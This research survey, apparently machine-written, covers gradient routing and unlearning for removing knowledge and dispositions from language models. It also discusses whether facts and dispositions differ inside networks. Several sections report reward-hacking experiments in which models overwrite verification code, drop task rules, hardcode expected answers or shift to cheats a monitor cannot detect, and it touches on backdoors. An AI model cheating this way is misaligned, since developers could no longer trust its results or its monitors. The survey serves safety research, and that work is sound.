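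A toy case shows how it could work. Suppose a model's output for a certain kind of example is r + f, where r is a weight in the ordinary part of the network and f is a weight in the chosen part. Both start at 0, and the correct output is 1. Labeled examples change only f and raise it to 0.8. Unlabeled examples then need to raise the output by only 0.2. If r and f each rise by 0.1, deleting f leaves an output of 0.1. If the engineer had instead thrown out the labeled examples, the network would have learned the whole task from the unlabeled ones, and the output would be 1.

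Absorption requires the chosen part to be active while the model processes unlabeled examples. Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in another method that reserved a module for labeled data and switched it off for everything else. They also found that routing can affect words it doesn't target. When they routed only the word "California" to the first coordinate of the residual stream, words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also came to align with that coordinate.

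### Routing knowledge

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology and 1.94 nats on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and then on two virology examples, the loss was 0.18 nats above its original value on virology and 0.03 nats above it on web text. These increases make the correct next word fragment about 17% less probable on virology and about 3% less probable on web text.

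The comparison was uneven because the web text in the retraining was varied, while the virology retraining repeated the same two examples. When the researchers instead retrained on the original mixture of data, the virology loss remained about 0.1 nats higher than before the deletion, so the method had removed something, but not much.

Later versions worked much better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking. In this method, when text is labeled as unwanted, training changes only the chosen weights. When text is labeled as harmless, the network runs with those weights switched off, so the model learns to do without them. All other text trains the whole network as usual.

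The researchers used selective gradient masking to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for this knowledge. After they deleted these parts, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to match an ordinary model on biology. A model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350. After they used RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, biology returned within 50 steps. By the relearning test, selective gradient masking removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as not teaching it. It required about 5% more computing for the same performance on other subjects.

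Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabeled material leaked into the rest of the network. They trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled. After the deletion, the model retained as much Spanish ability as an ordinary model would learn from 0.7% of that unlabeled text. Unlabeled Spanish also produced proportionally larger gradients in the chosen weights than English did, which is direct evidence of absorption. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the remaining weights, so gradient size cannot fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

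Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on knowledge in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A score of 0.6 on their scale means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With half of the labels missing, an 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the subjects whose modules they had deleted, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. These scores are relative, and the researchers caution that larger models still know more about the removed subjects in absolute terms than smaller ones.

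The chosen part of the network can be too small for the training to work reliably. *LACUNA* (2026) describes training personal details into selected weights of two OLMo models. The models memorized the details reliably when 5% of the weights could change, but not when only 1% or 2% could. A large collection of facts needs more capacity than a single fact, which a rank-one edit can insert.

### Routing a tendency to cheat

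Reward hacking is convenient for a similar experiment. It means earning a high score in training in a way the designers did not intend, as the agents did when they rewrote code to pass a faulty test. Cloud and colleagues had already trained a behavior into a chosen part of a network in 2024, but only in a tiny network that moved around a grid of 25 squares.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models with a method called GRAFT. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number once. It also had to return the code that checks the answer, and it earned the full reward whenever its answer passed the version of the check it returned. It could therefore cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, removing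 the rule about using each number once, or swapping in an easier problem. An automatic monitor could detect only the replaced check.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Together they amount to about 0.7% of the model's size. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model attempts problems with both adapters active and receives the usual reward, whether or not it cheats.
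2. Attempts that the monitor does not flag update both adapters.
3. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
4. The retain adapter also practices alone, on programming problems where cheating is impossible.

At the end, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

| Qwen3-8B | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters active | Up to 38% |
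| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, forget adapter deleted | About 22% |
| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected cheats | About 26% |

The model without its forget adapter also had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than before training on a version of the game that did not allow cheating. Removing the adapter eliminated the cheating but kept most of what the model had learned about arithmetic.

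The 22% is the most important comparison because it shows that deleting half of the new neurons was not enough to stop the cheating. Deletion worked only if the cheating was in the deleted half, and routing put it there. The penalty failed because the model stopped replacing the check and instead learned to remove the rule about using each number once. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that this model was honest.

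Preventative steering reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. Inoculation prompting, in which researchers request the unwanted behavior during training and drop the request afterwards, also reduced the cheating without eliminating it. When the researchers made cheating possible on only half of the problems, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

### What the forget adapter contained

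The forget adapter also increased cheating on tasks other than the arithmetic game, which suggests that it had learned more than one trick. Ward and colleagues tested the model on two sets of programming problems, presented in nearly the same format as the game. With both adapters active, the model cheated on 39.6% of problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, compared with 11.5% before GRAFT training. It usually cheated by writing the expected answers directly into the code, which was not possible in the original game. On the other set, HumanEval, it cheated on 8.7% of problems, compared with 1.4% before training. Deleting the forget adapter returned both rates to about their original levels.

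The adapter had therefore learned something broader than replacing a check, but not a general tendency to cheat. In four of five further versions that looked less like the original game, the cheating rate with both adapters active stayed within about 2 points of the starting model's. In those four versions, deleting the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, so it contained some useful ability too.

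The adapter also cannot contain everything that cheating requires. To replace a check with one that always passes, a model has to read code, understand the check and write a working substitute, all of which the frozen model could already do. GRAFT localized the inclination to cheat but not the skill, much like a compact gate for a distributed skill. The knowledge experiments are a stricter test, because if the rest of a model's weights contain no virology, an adapter has no existing skill to switch on.

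Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models' work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model did not cheat on any of 99 tasks, while a model trained without routing cheated on roughly 80%. The original model and one trained only on honest records each cheated on roughly 30%. GRAFT therefore did more than undo the effect of the cheating records, and its model may have lost some willingness to follow instructions. Without the prompt, most methods produced little cheating. The researchers trained each model only once.

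### Whether absorption explains the result

GRAFT prevented kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect, which looks like absorption. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible explanations:

- Less exploration: a model that already earns the full reward by one cheat has little reason to try others.
- Inoculation: the forget adapter already makes undetected cheats likely, so they leave little for the retain adapter to learn.
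- Absorption: the forget adapter takes a larger share of whatever remains to be learned.

This meaning of absorption is narrower than Cloud and colleagues' original one. In the toy case, inoculation is the drop from 1 to 0.2 in what remains to be learned. Absorption in the narrower sense would mean that f accounts for more than half of the remaining 0.2.

In the arithmetic game, less exploration may be enough to explain the result, because the undetected cheats never became common in training. The result with Qwen3-8B is therefore poor evidence for absorption. Six simpler tasks with a model of 135 million parameters are a better test. In one, the model earned a bonus for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answer, and the monitor could not detect "indeed". In some of these tasks the model kept using undetected cheats throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still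 removed them. But when the researchers compared gradients in the two adapters, they did not see the strong separation that Shilov and colleagues had found for Spanish, so the evidence for absorption is better for knowledge than for behavior.

The simpler tasks also showed how GRAFT can fail. In one that asked for sums, the monitor originally detected "indeed" but not the other bonus words. When the researchers had it detect the other words but not "indeed", the model still cheated about 60% of the time after they deleted the forget adapter. The forget adapter had evidently not generalized from the detected cheats to the undetected ones. In a version of a sorting task, the model copied out the unsorted list on every problem and never practiced sorting, so the retain adapter had no useful skill to learn. A penalty did slightly better there because it gave the model some incentive to sort.

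### Routing without labels

GRAFT still needs a monitor to label some cheating. Ward and colleagues cite a blog post about an attempt to replace the monitor with a steering vector computed from pairs of cheating and honest solutions. An early version on programming problems seemed to eliminate cheating, but so did a direction that distinguished vampires from werewolves. The examples of cheating came from a different source than the model's other attempts, and almost any meaningful direction could separate the two sources. Once the model produced all the attempts itself, no steering vector identified the cheating reliably enough to route it.

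The vector was more useful as a starting point. The experimenter gave two adapters opposite starting values along the cheating direction, trained both on everything, and deleted the one that started on the cheating side. Cheating fell from 52.9% to 19.5%. But when the experimenter swapped the starting values, the remaining model cheated only slightly more, at 22%, so much of the reduction may have come from deleting half of what the model had learned. A direction that can steer a behavior is evidently not always precise enough to determine where training will put that behavior.

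### Dispositions acquired in pretraining

These results show that an inclination to cheat can be localized under favorable conditions. The cheats were simple enough for a short rule to detect. The model rarely cheated before the experiment, and its original weights could not change, so nearly everything it learned about cheating had to go into new neurons. Dispositions acquired in pretraining lack these advantages. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that the toxic persona feature is already active in the base version of GPT-4o. By that stage, the relevant weights are no longer separate from the rest.

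Routing would have to begin much earlier, and such a disposition might be too broad to isolate this way. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. All articles shared 500 neurons in each layer, and each article also used its own selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. When the researchers switched off an article's own neurons, the model lost most of the facts that appeared only in that article but kept the facts that other articles repeated. The shared neurons store what many sources have in common. Flattery appears in letters, reviews, novels and advertisements, so a model like this would probably store it there too.

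A developer could label flattery itself, as Roland and colleagues did for virology, instead of separating documents by source. But virology usually takes up a whole document, while flattery may take up one sentence of a story. A model also has to recognize flattery to predict how the other characters will respond. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

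Research on toxic language suggests that methods designed for knowledge do not transfer easily to behavior. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from an approach similar to RMU, and attributes them to toxicity being spread across layers. *CausalDetox* (2026) proposes concentrating toxicity in selected attention heads of an already trained model, by fine-tuning those heads until they are both necessary and sufficient for predicting it.

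The choice of pretraining data can also make a disposition easier to separate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same clean text plus increasing amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The models became more toxic as the amount increased, but probes in their attention heads also detected toxicity more accurately. Up to a point, models trained on more toxic text produced less of it once the researchers steered them away from it. This is evidence that toxicity became easier to control, but not that it could be removed from the network. The likely reason is that when a concept is more common in the training data, its direction in the model's activations overlaps less with those of unrelated concepts.

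A fair comparison between knowledge and behavior would use the same stage of training for both. Roland and colleagues have partly done this for knowledge placed in new parameters. They pretrained a model without virology and the other subjects, then trained low-rank adapters on those subjects. With complete labels, deleting the adapters worked about as well as deleting modules trained from the start. The comparison still lacks a disposition routed throughout pretraining. Researchers could label flattery in the training text, route it to chosen neurons, delete those neurons, and measure whether flattery returns any faster than it emerges in a model that never saw the labeled text.

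## Whether the line between facts and dispositions holds inside a network

Comparing how well training isolates knowledge with how well it isolates behavior assumes that the two are different kinds of thing. Philosophers dispute how deep the difference is even in people. A network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so the difference may not exist there in a form that matters to an engineer.

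### Knowing that and knowing how

Gilbert Ryle drew the best-known version of the line in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that knowing how to play the piano is a different kind of knowledge from knowing a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several of his arguments, the most famous of which is a regress. Considering a fact is itself something a person can do well or badly. If acting intelligently always required considering a fact first, then considering that fact would require considering another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle also argued that telling a poor player every relevant truth about a game would not make him play well, and that people can partly know how to do something but do not partly know a single fact.

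His opponents, the intellectualists, reply that people can act on knowledge without deliberately considering it, as when a driver brakes at a red light. They hold that knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of moving is a way to swim. A beginner can learn this fact when an instructor points at a swimmer, yet still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists therefore add that the swimmer must represent the fact in a practical way. Pavese compares such a representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out.

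These arguments give little reason to expect a network to store facts and dispositions differently. An MLP layer applies its weights directly to its input, without first looking them up, so the regress does not arise. Factual knowledge in a network can also come in degrees, because training gradually raises the probability of the right answer.

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, looked for the line experimentally. They trained a 25-million-parameter transformer to memorize random token sequences, which stood in for facts, and to search graphs breadth-first, which is a procedure. They then froze all but one type of component and taught the model either new sequences or a different procedure, depth-first search.

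| Component trained | Accuracy on the new procedure | New sequences stored, in bits per trained parameter | Old sequences kept after learning the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: where heads read from | About 91.2% | 1.54 | 54% |
| Attention: what heads copy | About 91.2% | 2.30 | 19% |
| MLP layers | 90.5% | 2.80 | 28% |

MLP layers were best at storing sequences. They were nearly as good as attention at the procedure, but only because they have more parameters. With about as many trained parameters as the attention updates, they reached roughly 86%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which recalled 92.2% of new questions and answers when its MLP layers were trained on them and 46.5% when all of its attention was trained instead.

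The last column of the table complicates this interpretation. Changing what the heads copy made the model lose more of the old sequences than changing the MLP layers did, even though the sequences were stored mainly in the MLP layers. When Peng and colleagues mixed 1% of the old sequences into the training, the order reversed, and the model kept 76% of the old sequences after the attention update and 56% after the MLP update. The attention update had apparently disrupted access to sequences that were still in the network.

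Facts and skills differ in which components suit them best, but both depend on the whole network. Peng and colleagues did not test dispositions, which differ from both facts and skills because a model can know how to flatter but rarely do it.

### Belief as a disposition

Some philosophers hold that believing something is a disposition. On this view, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act and react as though it is, for example by saying so when asked and being surprised by a dry street. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) defends a version inspired by Ryle that also includes dispositions to think and feel in certain ways. If this account is right, a model's knowledge of the capital of France is also a disposition, and there is no contrast between facts and dispositions to explain. The rival account, representationalism, holds that a belief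 is a stored representation that plays a certain role in thought. Anyone who calls factual knowledge a stored association is already assuming representationalism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a standard objection to simple dispositional accounts. Two people who both expect rain will behave differently if one of them likes getting wet, so no fixed behavior goes with the belief. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever

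p × d > c

where p is how probable they think rain is, d is how much they dislike getting wet, and c is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. If p is 0.8, d is 5 and c is 2, the product is 4 and they carry it. Lowering p to 0.2 makes the product 1, and lowering d to 1 instead makes it 0.8, so they leave the umbrella at home in either case. Watching them leave the house cannot show which number changed. But a change in p would also affect whether they water the garden and what they say about the weather, while a change in d would affect whether they walk through a lawn sprinkler.

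Facts and dispositions may be distinguishable by their scope. A fact concerns a particular subject, but a model can use it for many goals. For example, it can use the location of the Colosseum to answer a quiz, plan a holiday or mislead a tourist. A disposition, such as a tendency to flatter, favors some actions over others and can operate on many subjects. Such a tendency can be harmful, but it can't be false in the way a stored association can.

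Facts in real networks meet this standard only partly. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can depend on different components to recall the same fact in different question formats. Editing a fact also often fails to update the model's answers about the fact's simplest consequences. To that extent, a model's knowledge resembles a bundle of dispositions to answer particular questions more than a single entry that can be used for any goal.

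### Behavior learned from descriptions

A model can also acquire a behavior from a description of it. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots' answers. The researchers then gave the models a chatbot's name and questions, without mentioning the chatbot's task. To succeed, a model had to use information from training that was not in the prompt. The researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

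GPT-3 performed the right task 2% of the time before fine-tuning and at most 6% of the time after training on 300 copies of each description. Training on 300 paraphrases instead raised the rate to 17%. Recalling a description was easier than acting on it, and even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions well. Storing a fact about a behavior therefore sometimes produced the behavior without any demonstrations, but not reliably.

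Berglund and colleagues illustrate what else a model might need with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he doesn't look for the medicine until he realizes that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might store the fact that a certain assistant flatters people, but flatter people only when playing that assistant. The same stored content would then be a fact about someone else in one conversation and part of a disposition in another. The duck character invented by Hahm and colleagues fits this description, since the documents about it affected the model's advice only after further training put the model in the role. Pretraining text also describes AI assistants, so some of a chat model's dispositions may have begun as facts about assistants, though nobody has measured how many.

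Changing what a model says about a behavior can leave its disposition toward that behavior in place. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then defended this view under direct questioning, in related tasks and in debates.

The researchers next trained the model to cheat on programming problems, which normally makes it more misaligned in general. A system prompt describing the cheating as acceptable prevented this, so a real belief that it was acceptable should have too. But the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without them, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The gap remained when the researchers left out the one test on which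 the documents alone had caused misalignment.

Documents could still shape a later disposition when they introduced a new association. Another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. The model gave substantially more consequentialist reasons on moral questions only after it had both seen these documents and learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can form a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. They tested one model in one training environment, and their documents contained very little text compared with pretraining, so a larger effort might override an old association. But someone who only asked the model for its opinion would have concluded that the documents had worked.

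### Reporting a learned behavior

A disposition can also seem to give rise to a fact. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky options and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had described them that way. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that very small updates could produce such reports. With a rank-one adapter in a single layer, all of one model's answers about its attitude to risk matched its training, and so did 85% of another model's answers about whether it wrote insecure code. A single steering vector worked about as well.

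This might mean that the model has learned a fact about itself, but a vector that pushes it toward the concept of risk would be a simpler explanation. One of the test questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Such a vector could lead the model both to choose the gamble and to answer "risk". Wang, Engels and colleagues propose a similar account, in which training finds a general representation that the model already uses for many purposes. The choice and the report would then be two effects of one variable, and the model would not need to have learned anything about its choices.

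The vectors fit this explanation. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and that each produced few correct reports about the other behavior. If the model had one general mechanism for describing itself, the two would probably overlap somewhat.

A model can also have a disposition that it cannot report. The model that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained to take risks only after a trigger phrase did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had a backdoor. Betley and colleagues had more success with the same task. Jose and Stastny observed nearly the opposite failure, in which the model's statements changed but its later behavior did not change to match.

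*Looking Inward* (2024) provides better evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. It reports that models trained to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations were more accurate than other models trained on the same data. When the behavior of the self-predicting models changed, their predictions changed too. These models seem to have used information about themselves that was not in the training examples, and such information could count as factual knowledge of a disposition.

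### Skills that a vector can call up

Skills can have a compact trigger too. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a model will usually continue with opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes vectors, computed from attention head outputs on such prompts, that make a model perform the task without examples. The paper concludes that they are "references to functions", because simply making certain words more likely could not explain their effects. Adding the vectors in late layers has almost no effect, which makes sense if later layers have to carry out the function.

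Vectors can also elicit harder skills. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training only steering vectors improved mathematics scores about as much as training the whole model for nearly every combination of model and data tested. The paper's working assumption is that a vector can amplify what a network already contains but cannot create anything new.

A function vector triggers a skill, an entity cell gives access to facts about a person, and the refusal direction triggers a refusal. In each case, a compact trigger selects content that is spread more widely, so having such a trigger does not distinguish dispositions from facts.

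### Other places to draw the line

The weights might divide more cleanly between memorized content and mechanisms that many inputs share. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by the curvature of the loss. Suppose that disturbing one component raises the loss by 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while disturbing another raises it by 100 on one text and has no effect on the rest. The second component matters far more to that one text, but its average effect is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the first. Low average curvature is therefore a sign of content that few texts use.

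For a weight matrix W, the researchers found the main directions vⱼ of its inputs, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients at its output, with strengths λᵢ. They wrote the matrix as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and estimated the curvature of each component as λᵢμⱼ. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They needed examples of memorized text only to choose which layers to edit.

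| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Facts fall between memorized text and shared mechanisms, and where a fact falls depends largely on how common it is. Editing the model barely changed its accuracy on countries' largest cities but reduced its accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest relations, by 78%. The edit harmed arithmetic, a skill, more than factual recall. In one example, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

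The experiment did not include dispositions, so where they would fall is a guess. Flattery can occur in so many conversations that it probably relies on shared mechanisms, and Nadaf found that the loss was more sharply curved in the weight directions used by misaligned training than in random ones. A tendency tied to a rare trigger would more likely resemble memorized text. If so, curvature separates common content from rare content, and some facts and some dispositions would fall on each side. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories permanently, and they note that low-curvature directions might contain precise mechanisms instead of memorized content.

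Facts and dispositions might also differ in how much storage they need. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) divides a model's parameters among facts, procedures and language. It cites estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or at most about 3.6. A collection of facts therefore needs a minimum number of parameters, whereas better training can fit procedures into fewer. A disposition that relies on existing skills may need very little storage, but so does a single fact. A tendency to flatter 10,000 particular people and nobody else would need about as much storage as a list of their names.

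Dispositions also tend to affect a model's behavior on many inputs, whereas most facts matter for only a few. Backdoors are an exception because they are dispositions that few inputs trigger, and some facts can affect a great many inputs. For example, if a model took it to be true that nobody would ever check its answers, this could affect its behavior in almost every conversation.

The editing experiments best fit a line between content triggered by a name, as facts usually are, and content triggered by a situation, as dispositions usually are. But names can also trigger some procedures and dispositions. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a model on the inputs and outputs of functions such as 3x + 2, each with a random six-letter name. Adding a vector only at the name was enough for the model to describe the function in words and code. The name Pangolin triggers a disposition, and an edit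 that acted only on that name might be as narrow as an edit about the Eiffel Tower.

Further training can change what triggers a behavior. Berglund and colleagues took a model that had learned Pangolin's description and had it review films as Pangolin. They rewarded it with up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 training steps it wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model that had never seen the description did not discover the larger reward. The trained model also tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names, so an edit that acted only on the name Pangolin would probably no longer have stopped the behavior.
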